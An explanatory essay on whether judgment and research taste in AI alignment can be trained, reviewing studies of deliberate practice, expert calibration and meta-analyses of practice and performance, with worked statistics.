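# Can Judgment Be Trained? Deliberate Practice, Expert Intuition and Research Taste in AI Alignment

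## What would it mean to train judgment?

Judgment is estimating or choosing under uncertainty, when nobody can compute the right answer from the facts at hand. A doctor uses it to decide whether a rash is dangerous, and a scientist uses it to decide whether an idea is worth a year's work. Psychologists who study judgment and decision making, a field that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reshaped in the 1970s, have mostly catalogued errors. Those who study expertise, starting with Adriaan de Groot and his work on chess masters, ask how people come to perform unusually well. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review both literatures and find that since the 1990s the two groups have largely agreed that expert judgment exists but develops only under certain conditions.

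Those conditions matter in practice to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. These researchers want to get better at choosing what to work on, and they must choose long before they can tell whether the work was worth doing.

### Judgment, knowledge and skill

Suppose a researcher has six months of funding and time for only one of two projects, both about detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users. In project A, she would test an existing detection method on several newer models. In project B, she would try to find out whether any such method could still work on models far more capable than today's.

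The researcher needs some knowledge that she can look up, such as what earlier papers reported, how the method works and what the computing time will cost. She also needs skill to carry out the work. The clearest cases of skill are physical, such as a tennis serve. The player knows what a good serve is but finds it hard to get the arm to do it, and sees a second later whether the ball landed in or out. The researcher could have all the relevant knowledge and skill and still not know which project to pick. She also has to estimate how likely each project is to work and how much it would matter if it did, and she can't look up those estimates.

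Experience blurs these boundaries. Larrick and Feiler describe how a learner driver starts with explicit instructions, such as checking the blind spot, and after enough repetition follows them without thinking. Expert judgment can become automatic in the same way. De Groot asked chess masters to think aloud about a position, and they quickly produced a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. A practised judgment can therefore be as fast and as hard to explain as a serve. The two still differ in how the person finds out whether she got it right.

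*Judgment and Decision Making* (Vohs and Luce, 2018) distinguishes judgments from decisions. A judgment is a conclusion about whether something is good or bad, or likely or unlikely. A decision is a commitment to one option among several, and scholars evaluate the process behind it separately from its outcome. Suppose the researcher gives project A an 80% chance of success and project B a 20% chance, and thinks a success in B would be worth ten times as much. The textbook method is to multiply chance by value, which gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for B. If her estimates are right, B is the better choice even though it will fail four times out of five. Anyone who graded her decision on that single outcome would probably call it a bad one.

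Her estimates of 80% and 20% can be wrong in a sense that her preferences can't. The Practice's *Decision Science* (2022) summarizes a review by Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Broomell, who hold that decision science has a standard of accuracy for judgments but none for preferences. If she picks project A because she enjoys running experiments, she has made no error of judgment. The "ten times as much" depends partly on facts about future AI systems and partly on what she cares about. Training her judgment would mean making the factual part more accurate.

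### Experts by reputation and experts by performance

The researcher might ask an expert which project to choose, but people call someone an expert on two different grounds. One is reputation, meaning that colleagues defer to the person, who has the degrees and publications and sounds confident. *Expertise and Society* uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term for such people, "reputational experts." The other is measured performance. Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance." They require the performance to be reproducible because almost every outcome involves some luck. In one study they cite, economists whose extreme predictions had come true did much worse on later predictions.

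The two grounds can conflict because colleagues see a person's publications and hear her confidence, but rarely see a count of her right and wrong judgments. In Larrick and Feiler's example, an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without ever predicting anything correctly.

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts' reputations predict their accuracy. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do on factual questions from their own field, then answered between five and ten such questions. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, even in workshops where most people were strangers who had each given an introduction of about a minute. Peer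 ratings also rose with years of experience, but they had no statistically significant relationship with the accuracy of a person's answers in any of the six workshops.

This evidence against reputation is weaker than it may sound. Each analysis covered only 13 to 25 people and measured accuracy noisily, with just five to ten questions, so it could easily have missed a modest link. After participants discussed the questions and answered again, the higher-rated people were somewhat closer to the truth in four of the six workshops, though in one of those four the relationship fell just short of significance. Still, participants agreed about who was expert far more closely than their ratings matched anyone's results, so such agreement is a poor substitute for a test.

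### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how close a judgment comes to the truth. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose the researcher gives each of ten projects that colleagues are about to start an 80% chance of producing a clear result within six months. If eight do, she is well calibrated at that level of confidence. If only six do, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if all ten do, underconfident by 20.

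Good calibration does not guarantee much accuracy. A colleague who gave 100% to the eight projects that succeeded and 0% to the two that failed would be as perfectly calibrated as the researcher, but only the colleague could tell the projects apart. A common scoring method counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then averages the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. The researcher scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, while her colleague gets a perfect score of 0.

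It also takes many more than ten forecasts to tell good calibration from luck. If every project had an independent 80% chance of success, six or fewer of the ten would succeed about one time in eight, so a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities could look overconfident by chance.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports a test of 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people, in which people gave a probability with each answer. Twelve people without training got 68% right with an average confidence of 74%, so they were overconfident. Eight people who researched overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, got 75% right with an average confidence of 68%. They were underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence. The 15 people whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had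 earlier trained with feedback on their calibration had the best calibration score, although they got the fewest questions right, 67%.

The authors were cautious about that last result. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the trained group may have been lucky to get a test about as difficult as the ones they had trained on. A person's calibration score applies to a particular set of questions and may change on a different set.

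### Correlation, variance explained and effect size

Most of the evidence on practice and judgment comes as one of three statistics.

A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Suppose three researchers have practised forecasting for 100, 200 and 300 hours and score 60, 50 and 70 on a test. Relative to the group averages, their hours are −1, 0 and +1 (in hundreds) and their scores are 0, −1 and +1 (in tens). To get the correlation, we multiply each researcher's two numbers, add the products, and divide by the square root of the two lists' sums of squares multiplied together: r = (0 + 0 + 1) / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

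Variance explained is the square of a correlation, here 0.5² = 0.25, or 25%. It is the share of the differences between people that is statistically associated with the other measure. "Explained" is misleading, because the calculation is the same whether practice causes high scores, high scorers enjoy practising, or something else produces both. Squaring can also make a result sound weaker. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, which is 72% of the variance. A correlation of 0.3, which *Meaningful Associations Redux* lists as "medium" in the usual guidelines, is 9%.

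A standardized effect size, often written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread within the groups. If trained researchers average 70 on a test, untrained ones average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, then d = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average trained person would then do better than about 69% of the untrained group. For two groups of equal size, the same result converts to a correlation of about 0.24, or 6% of variance explained. The same finding can therefore be reported as "better than 69% of the untrained" or as "6% of the variance", so it helps to check which measure an author is using.

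Some studies test the same people before and after training. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, argues that for questions about change within a person, the best effect sizes account for the correlation between the two sets of scores. These can differ from the effect size for a comparison of two separate groups, even when the raw gain in points is identical.

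### AI alignment and research taste

Alignment is part of AI safety, which also covers risks such as deliberate misuse. Some alignment work has a clear measure of success, but much of it does not. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE* (2026) that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, and that detecting deception depends on working out what a model believes and intends. The researcher's project B has both problems.

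Research taste is the ability to judge which research problems, ideas and approaches are worth pursuing. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes it roughly as choosing good problems to work on. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, also counts scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance as part of it. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that research taste is "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill" to cultivate in technical researchers.

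Research taste may be partly a matter of preference. Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals and then discuss their disagreements in pairs. Before those discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to chance. They traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty. Evidence could in principle settle the factual disputes, but it is less clear what could settle a dispute about how much novelty should count. Nobody carried out the proposals as part of the study, so its figures show how much the researchers agreed, not whose taste was better.

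Alignment researchers ask whether taste can be trained mainly because they are short of people who have it. The organizations that MATS Research interviewed have too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who want to join, so they look for people who can direct themselves. Many also expect AI to reduce the need for junior technical staff within two to five years and to make judgment about research more valuable. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that strategic judgment and the ability to turn vague concerns into precise questions are already the main bottleneck. Both sources rely on impressions and forecasts from people in the field rather than measurements of taste. The usual way to acquire taste is slow because testing a single idea can take months, as Olah notes.

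The field relies heavily on reputation when hiring. According to MATS Research, the strongest signal a candidate can have is that someone at the organization has worked with her, or that a trusted colleague vouches for her. An employer can learn much more from months of working with someone than participants in Burgman and colleagues' workshops learned from one-minute introductions, but still has no record of which of her research bets succeeded.

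### Three separate questions

"Does practice work?" can mean at least three things, and a study that answers one of them may have little bearing on the others.

An experimenter can test whether practice improves people's performance by training some people, leaving similar people untrained, and comparing the two groups afterwards. The training can range from simple repetition to deliberate practice, in which a qualified teacher sets the tasks and the learner gets immediate feedback. For the researcher choosing between projects, the question is whether she would choose better after such training than without it.

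Researchers usually judge whether practice explains the differences between people by correlating hours of practice with performance, but this correlation can mislead in both directions. If everyone in a research group practises for exactly 200 hours and improves a great deal, practice explains none of the differences between them, because they all practised the same amount. Hours and performance can also be correlated when practice does little. Larrick and Feiler note that children with less talent for sport or music may become discouraged and stop, so the more talented children accumulate more hours.

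Improvement at one task may not carry over to others. Larrick and Feiler report that experts' superior performance seldom extends beyond their own domain, so skill at escaping checkmate has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud. The researcher could practise predicting which small experiments will give a clear answer within a week, check her predictions every Friday, and become both accurate and well calibrated. To learn whether that practice helps her choose between project A and project B, she would have to test it on choices of that kind.

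## What is deliberate practice, and what did the first studies show?

The idea of deliberate practice grew out of an experiment on memory for digits. In 1929 the psychologists Martin and Fernberger had reported that two college students learned to repeat lists of 14 digits after about 50 hours of practice, but did not explain how. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls that he and William Chase, of Carnegie Mellon University, set out to redo the study and watch the improvement happen. They recruited Steve Faloon, a typical undergraduate.

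Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe the procedure. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. If he got the list right, the next one was a digit longer, and if he got it wrong, a digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking. Over about two years and more than 250 hours in the laboratory, his average rose from 7 digits to about 80. (Later accounts usually give 79 digits after more than 200 hours.)

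On the fourth day Faloon said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he first reported turning digits into running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later found other meanings for groups of digits that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. He also developed a fixed way of arranging the groups to recall them in order. Another volunteer kept pace with him for four days but never found such a system, hardly improved and quit after a couple of weeks.

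One person's success can't show how many people could do the same, and the comparison with the volunteer who quit does not isolate the effect of the method, because that volunteer was also unmotivated. Faloon's memory did not improve in general either, as his span for random consonants stayed at about seven. But Chase and Ericsson chose a beginner because nobody can tell how much an established expert owes to unusual ability they already had. Faloon started with an ordinary memory, and with practice he reached a span four times longer than any in the earlier literature.

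### From the laboratory to the music academy

*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes the next step as a search for everyday training that produces gains as large as Faloon's. Ericsson and two colleagues in Berlin began with a century of laboratory research on learning, which had found that people improved most when they were trying to improve, the task suited what they already knew, they got immediate, informative feedback, and they repeated the same or similar tasks. Classical music seemed to meet all these conditions. Its teachers had refined their methods over centuries, and their students spent hours each day working alone on assigned tasks.

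*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated the "best" students, who might become international soloists, and the "good" students from the same department. The third group came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and would probably become teachers. The groups were similar in age and sex, and every student had played for at least ten years.

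An interviewer asked each violinist how many hours a week she had practised alone in every year since she took up the instrument. The researchers converted the answers to yearly totals and added them up. By age 18 the best violinists had accumulated an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras reported an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, almost the same as the best students. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the best group's average by early adulthood as around 10,000 hours. A second study compared 12 expert pianists with 12 amateurs. By age 18 the experts had averaged 7,606 hours and the amateurs 1,606.

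Memories of childhood practice may be unreliable, so the researchers also had the violinists keep a diary for a week, in blocks of 15 minutes. The violinists' estimates of their current practice were about five hours a week too high, but they correlated with the diaries at 0.74, and all three groups overestimated by similar amounts. This is decent support for the estimates of current practice, but much weaker support for a 23-year-old's memory of practice at age nine.

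Ericsson and colleagues extended their conclusions well beyond violinists, writing that differences in people's ultimate performance "can largely be accounted for" by how much they have practised. They rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports, though they allowed that temperament might make some people readier to practise. They also called it impossible for someone who has practised less to catch up with people who started earlier and keep practising as much as they can sustain. These claims covered expert performance, meaning skills that teachers already know how to train. They did not cover original contributions to a field, which Ericsson and colleagues described as "by definition, not directly instructable."

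The data could not support all of these conclusions. Nobody assigned the students to practise more or less, and the authors acknowledged that they had not designed the studies to test whether talented people simply practise more. The groups' practice hours also overlapped. The published test statistics imply that the standard deviation within each group was about 2,200 hours, roughly the gap between the averages for the best and the good violinists. If the hours followed a bell curve, a random member of the good group would have practised more than a random member of the best group about one time in four.

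Ericsson and colleagues had also predicted that people would find deliberate practice effortful and not very enjoyable. The violinists did rate practising alone high for effort, at 8.0 out of 10. But they rated it 7.2 for pleasure, slightly above their average of 6.5 for all the listed activities, which included shopping and household chores.

Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) made the study famous by calling 10,000 hours "the magic number" for true expertise, but the study contains no such threshold. The figure was an average for one group of students at one age, when they were still in training. Ericsson and Harwell estimate that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours of practice. They also object that Gladwell counted work and public performances, which the 1993 paper had explicitly distinguished from deliberate practice. However, Hambrick and colleagues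 quote a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Ericsson himself gives 10,000 hours as the minimum for winning international competitions.

### The strict definition

Ericsson and Harwell set out four criteria for deliberate practice:

1. A well-qualified teacher trains the learner individually, working out what this particular person could improve before the next lesson and which proven technique would help.
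2. The teacher can convey the goal, and the learner can hold it in mind while practising.
3. The teacher can describe a practice activity that serves the goal and gives the learner immediate feedback on each attempt.
4. The learner can make repeated, revised attempts that gradually approach the goal.

The second criterion is harder to meet than it looks, because the learner has to imagine a performance she can't yet produce. Psychologists call this imagined performance a mental representation. Suppose a violinist is working on a fast passage that comes out uneven. She plays it with an idea of how it should sound, compares the result with that idea, and notices that the third note is late. She works out the cause, perhaps a slow change of finger position, and tries again. At the next lesson her teacher points out differences she has missed, which sharpens her idea of the target. When she reaches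 the goal, the teacher sets a new one.

Learners without a good enough mental representation of what they are aiming for can't compare their performance with it, so they can't use feedback to improve. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study that filmed children aged seven to nine practising music alone. Their instruments gave them immediate feedback, but the children did not recognize their mistakes, so they played the piece through a few times and got essentially no better.

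Most people let an everyday skill such as driving become automatic. In Ericsson's account, expert performers resist this and keep refining their mental representations, which lets them control and adjust what they do.

### Other kinds of practice

Much useful practice fails at least one of the four criteria. In purposeful practice, a person works alone on a specific improvement but has no teacher who knows proven methods. Serious chess players do this when they study positions from books and databases. Ericsson and Harwell use the term "structured practice" for group training designed by a coach or teacher, such as a football team's drills. This training may work well but isn't tailored to each player's weaknesses. They also use the term much more broadly, for any activity designed to improve performance. Naive practice is just doing the activity, as when friends play tennis or a professional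 does her job.

Work is a poor substitute for practice, partly because mistakes at work can have serious consequences. People under pressure to perform rely on methods they trust and have little reason to try better ones. They also encounter any particular difficulty only occasionally. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of a baseball batter, who may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with only one or two testing his particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, he could face several hundred pitches.

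Even solitary practice at an instrument can stop producing improvement. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of pianists in which the older experts had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the young experts for 17,927. The older experts who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week could match the young ones but were no better. After leaving the academy, they had practised mostly to maintain their existing skills. Aging may have cancelled some of their gains, so the comparison doesn't prove that they gained nothing from the extra 40,000 hours, but it does show why total hours are a crude measure of training.

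### The 2019 replication

*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study in Cleveland, Ohio. Recruiting 39 violinists took more than four years. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music nominated 13 "best" and 13 "good" students, and another 13 came from a neighbouring university's music department, which had lower admission standards.

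In Berlin, participants had heard the purpose of the study before their interviews, and nothing suggests that the interviewers were unaware of who was in which group. Either could have biased the estimates toward the expected result. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know the violinists' groups, and the violinists did not know the purpose of the study or that there were groups. Macnamara and Maitra also registered their hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data. After asking about practicing alone, they asked separately about teacher-designed practice.

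| Average hours by age 18 | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Third group | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The least accomplished group had again practised much less than the others. But the best violinists had practised less on average than the good ones, and most of them had practised less than the good group's average. The difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance.

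In Macnamara and Maitra's Cleveland replication, practice alone explained 26% of the variance in skill level. They compare this with 48% in the original study by Ericsson and colleagues, which probably exaggerates the drop. The 48% comes from comparing the top two groups combined with the third, while the 26% covers all three groups separately. Ericsson and colleagues reported two F statistics for their group differences, 4.59 and 11.86, with 27 degrees of freedom. These give (4.59 + 11.86) / (4.59 + 11.86 + 27) = 0.38, or 38% for three groups. The 26% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 44%, so the replication is compatible with an effect about as large as the original or a very small one.

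The results for the top two groups also call for caution because the best and good violinists in Cleveland may have been close in skill, which would leave little difference for practice to explain. In Berlin, the best violinists had clearly done better in competitions than the good ones, averaging 2.9 successful entries against 0.6. In Cleveland, the averages were 13.3 and 8.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Cleveland students had also entered many more competitions overall, and Macnamara and Maitra suggest that practice may matter less for differences among people who are already very good.

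The replication does undermine the claim that nobody can catch up. Some of Cleveland's best violinists had practised far less by age 18 than many whom their professors ranked lower.

### Does deliberate practice require a teacher?

Ericsson gave different answers over time about whether a teacher must design deliberate practice. The question matters to anyone whose field has no proven teaching methods, including a researcher choosing between two projects. The 1993 paper used the term for activities that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons, but its interviewers asked about all solitary practice, whoever had designed it. In 1996 Krampe and Ericsson wrote that a skilled teacher designs the activity. In 1998 Ericsson wrote that the designer could be "a teacher or the performers themselves."

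Hambrick and colleagues argue that Ericsson's standard of evidence changed along with the definition of deliberate practice. In 2014 the same three researchers had published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that practice mattered less than Ericsson had claimed. Ericsson rejected 87 of its 88 studies because they didn't meet his criteria, often because no teacher had supervised most of the practice. The rejected studies included his own work on darts players, Scrabble players and spelling-bee contestants, which he had previously presented as evidence for deliberate practice. The spelling paper was titled *Deliberate Practice Spells Success*. In 2019 Ericsson and Harwell accepted several of the rejected studies under a looser rule, which required only that a study describe individual sessions with a teacher as part of the practice it measured.

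Ericsson and Harwell reply that the critics mistook a description for a definition. The 1993 paper called deliberate practice a highly structured activity with the goal of improving performance, but they say this no more makes every such activity deliberate practice than "a dog is an animal" makes every animal a dog. They also concede that the paper "created a problem" by introducing just one new term, when many activities that don't meet the criteria still improve performance. The terms "purposeful practice" and "naive practice" were meant to cover these other activities.

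This is a fair answer about that one sentence, and the wording about teachers was there from the start. But it does not explain the 1998 definition, or why studies without teachers counted as support until critics used them. Hambrick and colleagues have the stronger argument about consistency.

There is little evidence on whether teachers make practice more effective. Macnamara and Maitra found no earlier study that measured only teacher-designed practice. In their own data, it explained 23% of the variance in skill, no better than the 26% for practice alone, and the violinists rated it slightly less relevant to improvement. But these violinists had started lessons at five or six, on average, and had studied with about five teachers each. Even the exercises they chose for themselves drew on years of instruction, so we can't infer from their results how well someone who had never had a teacher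 would do.

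## How much of the difference between performers does practice explain?

Steve Faloon's digit span grew because he practised, and nobody in this field doubts that practice can bring large gains. Researchers disagree about how far differences in practice explain the differences between people. The violin studies had too few participants to settle the question, even for music.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) is the broadest attempt to answer this question, though Ericsson later rejected almost all the studies it included. The meta-analysis screened 9,331 articles and kept 88 studies, with 157 correlations between practice and performance and 11,135 participants. Each study had to cite Ericsson's work, measure performance, and add up the time people had spent on something that could count as deliberate practice. Any structured activity meant to improve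 performance counted, whoever had designed it.

They corrected their results in 2018, which moved each percentage by no more than two points. Hambrick and colleagues report the corrected figures:

| Domain | Correlations | People | Variance explained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 5% |
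| Professions | 7 | 321 | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 14% |

The overall figure of 14% corresponds to a correlation of 0.38. If practice and performance both follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random from the same field, the one who has practised more will perform better about 62% of the time. Practice is therefore a useful clue to who is better, but this result falls well short of the 1993 claim that practice largely accounts for the differences.

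The overall figure also depends heavily on which studies were available. Half of the participants were in education, mostly university students whose "performance" was a course grade or a grade average. Ericsson and Harwell object that nobody can separate the hours a student spends on one course from the decade of schooling before it, and that one of the included studies counted time spent in lectures as practice. Their objection is reasonable, so the figures for games, music and sports are more informative than the average. Practice still left about three quarters of the variance unexplained in those fields.

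### Seven correlations from four occupations

The 1% figure for professions is relevant to professional judgment, but it comes from very little data. Macnamara and colleagues classified professional musicians under music and professional athletes under sports, which left only four occupations: computer programming, military aircraft piloting, soccer refereeing and insurance selling. In the original analysis, the average correlation was 0.05 (p = 0.62). If practice and performance were unrelated, studies like these would produce an average at least that far from zero about 62% of the time.

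Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.25. At the top of that range, practice would explain about 6% of the variance. So the data suggest that the average relationship in these studies was weaker than in music or chess, but they are too imprecise to show whether it was slightly positive, zero or slightly negative.

These people may also not have been practising the right thing. Three of the seven correlations came from a single study of soccer referees, and Ericsson and Harwell note that its authors considered most of the recorded hours irrelevant to making accurate calls. None of the seven measured practice alone. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that the figure may also be low because deliberate practice is harder to define in professions, or because people started their jobs with different amounts of knowledge. Someone who started out knowing less would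 need more practice to reach her colleagues' level, which would hide the benefit of practising.

The professions figure is barely evidence for or against practice helping a researcher choose between projects, because nobody in these studies was practising the choice of research problems or anything much like it. The 1% therefore doesn't show that practice would do nothing for her choices. Nor does the 24% for games apply to her, since chess players find out within hours whether they have won, much sooner than a researcher learns whether she chose well.

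### Where the correlations were stronger

The 2014 paper also compared different kinds of study. The breakdowns below are from the original analysis, in which the overall figure was 12% rather than 14%.

Macnamara and colleagues classified activities by predictability, based on how much the situation can change while the performer plans and acts and on how many actions are possible. As they predicted, practice explained more of the variance in predictable activities: 24% in highly predictable ones such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Raters who had not seen the correlations agreed closely on the classifications, so hindsight probably didn't shape them. But running and aviation emergencies differ in many ways besides predictability, and comparing studies can't show which difference matters.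 If the pattern holds generally, it is discouraging for research choices, because a field can change a great deal in the six months a project takes. Predictability is also one of the conditions that psychologists set for trusting an expert's intuition.

The results also depended on how practice was measured. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when interviewers asked people to recall it, 12% when people filled in a questionnaire, and only 5% when they or a computer kept a log. Macnamara and colleagues regard logs as the most accurate method, and infer that the true relationship may be weaker than their average estimates. That could be true if successful performers overestimate their hours because they assume they must have practised a lot. However, a log can cover only the period of the study, while an interview can go back to childhood, so the 5% figure may reflect only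 a few months of practice and the 20% figure a lifetime.

The measure of performance mattered too. Practice explained 26% of the difference between performers in studies that compared groups, such as amateurs and professionals, but only 8% in studies that used standardized scores, such as chess ratings. The Berlin violin study compared groups. Solitary practice, which Ericsson considered the most effective kind, explained 11%, almost the same as when all kinds of practice were included.

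All of these figures describe existing differences between people. Macnamara and colleagues excluded experiments that compared a trained group with an untrained one, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a person would gain from practising.

### How everyone can improve while hours explain nothing

It may seem that if practice improves everyone, the people who practise most must be the best. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Four researchers practise forecasting the results of small experiments and take the same test after every 100 hours. They all start with a score of 50, and then stop practising at different points:

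| Researcher | Start | 100 hours | 200 hours | 300 hours | 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 70 | stopped | | |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | 65 | stopped | |
| Chloe | 50 | 57 | 62 | 65 | stopped |
| Dev | 50 | 58 | 64 | 68 | 70 |

Every block of practice raised the score of the person who did it, which psychologists call a within-person effect. But the four people's final scores were 70, 65, 65 and 70 after 100, 200, 300 and 400 hours, so the correlation between hours and final scores is zero. Practice explains none of the variance between them, because Ana learned so fast that she matched Dev's score in a quarter of his hours.

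The between-person correlation can even be negative. Suppose Dev learned more slowly and reached only 64 after his 400 hours. All four would still have improved with every block of practice, but the correlation between hours and final scores would be −0.86. Someone who saw only the hours and final scores might conclude that practice was harmful.

Differences in learning speed can be large. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, in which practice explained 18% of the variance in ratings. Players who had reached master level reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of study, alone and with others, to get there. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that part of this range reflects how people practised rather than how fast they could learn, since some players may have spent long periods playing mostly social chess with little serious study. The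 data are compatible with both this explanation and differences in learning speed.

Someone deciding whether to practise needs evidence about how practice changes an individual's performance, and would learn more from one good experiment than from all 157 correlations. The correlations are more useful to someone who is hiring and wants to know how much weight to give to years of training.

### Two reanalyses

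Macnamara and colleagues made their data public, and two groups used it to argue that deliberate practice is more strongly related to performance when it is defined more narrowly.

Scott Miller and colleagues sorted the 88 studies into 70 that they considered to be about deliberate practice and 18 that they did not. *More confusion about deliberate practice* (Hambrick and Macnamara, 2019), a reply, reports that the correlation between practice and performance was 0.40 for the first set, 0.21 for the second and 0.38 for all 88. Removing the 18 studies raised the variance explained from 14% to only 16%.

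Hambrick and Macnamara also could not work out what rule Miller and colleagues had applied. They were supposed to count a study only if its methods section explicitly said that it estimated the effects of deliberate practice. Yet one of the 70 studies they counted was a study of young chess players in which the researchers wrote that they did not interpret their measures as deliberate practice. All 18 rejected studies were about education, where correlations were weak anyway. Miller and colleagues also called deliberate practice a within-person effect, because people perform better as they practise more. Hambrick and Macnamara replied that it can be a within-person or a between-person effect, depending on the analysis, and that Miller's group had analysed differences between people.

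Ericsson and Harwell were much more selective. They went through the individual correlations and kept those that met three criteria:

1. The study measured performance that the person could reproduce, such as race times or chess ratings. This ruled out course grades and coaches' opinions of their own players.
2. The practice was meant to improve the performance that the study tested. This ruled out studies that compared pianists' hours of preparing solo pieces with their ability to play unfamiliar music at sight.
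3. The hours covered practice alone or under individual supervision. This ruled out team training and any total that mixed the two.

Some of the exclusions are hard to dispute. In one study of athletes, the original totals included hours spent watching the sport on television. The international athletes had spent eight times as long in individual coaching as the state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as long watching the sport on television, so adding the hours together obscured the difference in coaching.

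Only 14 of the 157 correlations were left: five from games, five from sports, three from music, one from a spelling contest and none from the professions. The average correlation was 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance, about twice the original figure. The correlation was 0.56 for practice with a teacher or coach and 0.51 for practice without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a little more evidence that practising without a teacher can help, at least in fields such as chess, where players can learn from books and databases.

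Ericsson and Harwell then raised the 29% to 61% by correcting for measurement error. The reasoning is that if people misremember their hours, or perform unusually well or badly on the day of a test, the random errors will hide some of the true relationship. The size of the correction depends on the reliability of each measure, a number that would be 1 if repeated measurements always agreed. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

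corrected r = 0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78, and 0.78² = 0.61

The 61% is therefore an estimate of what practice would explain if researchers could measure everything perfectly, and it is sensitive to the assumptions. Hambrick and colleagues had used 0.8 for the reliability of practice in earlier work, partly because Ericsson himself had written that it typically falls between 0.7 and 0.8. With 0.8 for both measures, the estimate falls to 46%. Whether practice explains more than half of the differences between people depends on how badly they remember their practice. Ericsson and Harwell have some evidence for a lower reliability. In one study, athletes' estimates of their hours correlated at only 0.59 with their parents' estimates, and memories of practice 15 or 20 years ago are probably worse than memories of last year's.

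There are two other reasons for caution about the 61%. First, the starting figure comes from only 14 correlations, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.63 becomes 40% to 83% of variance after the correction. Second, the correction assumes that errors are random. If better performers tend to exaggerate their hours, the original correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

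Ericsson and Harwell chose their criteria when the correlations were already public and after years of dispute over what counted as deliberate practice, which leaves more room for bias than criteria fixed in advance. Even so, their 29% is a fair estimate for focused individual practice in fields with clear standards of performance, as is the 14% for the much looser collection of activities that people have called deliberate practice. Neither figure measures how much of the relationship is causal.

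### Practice among the elite

In 2016 Macnamara, Hambrick and a colleague published a second meta-analysis, which covered only sports. Among athletes who competed at national level or above, practice explained 1% of the variance in performance.

Ericsson and Harwell reply that this is to be expected from restriction of range. If a study includes only very good performers, their performance varies little, so practice has little variance to explain. The 1993 Berlin pianists, whose data appear twice in the 2014 meta-analysis, illustrate the point. Most of the relationship between practice and performance in their data was between the experts and the amateurs rather than within either group. When the analysis combined the two groups, the correlation was the second highest of the 157. A later paper analysed them separately, on a task easy enough for the amateurs, and its correlations ranked 130th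 and 155th.

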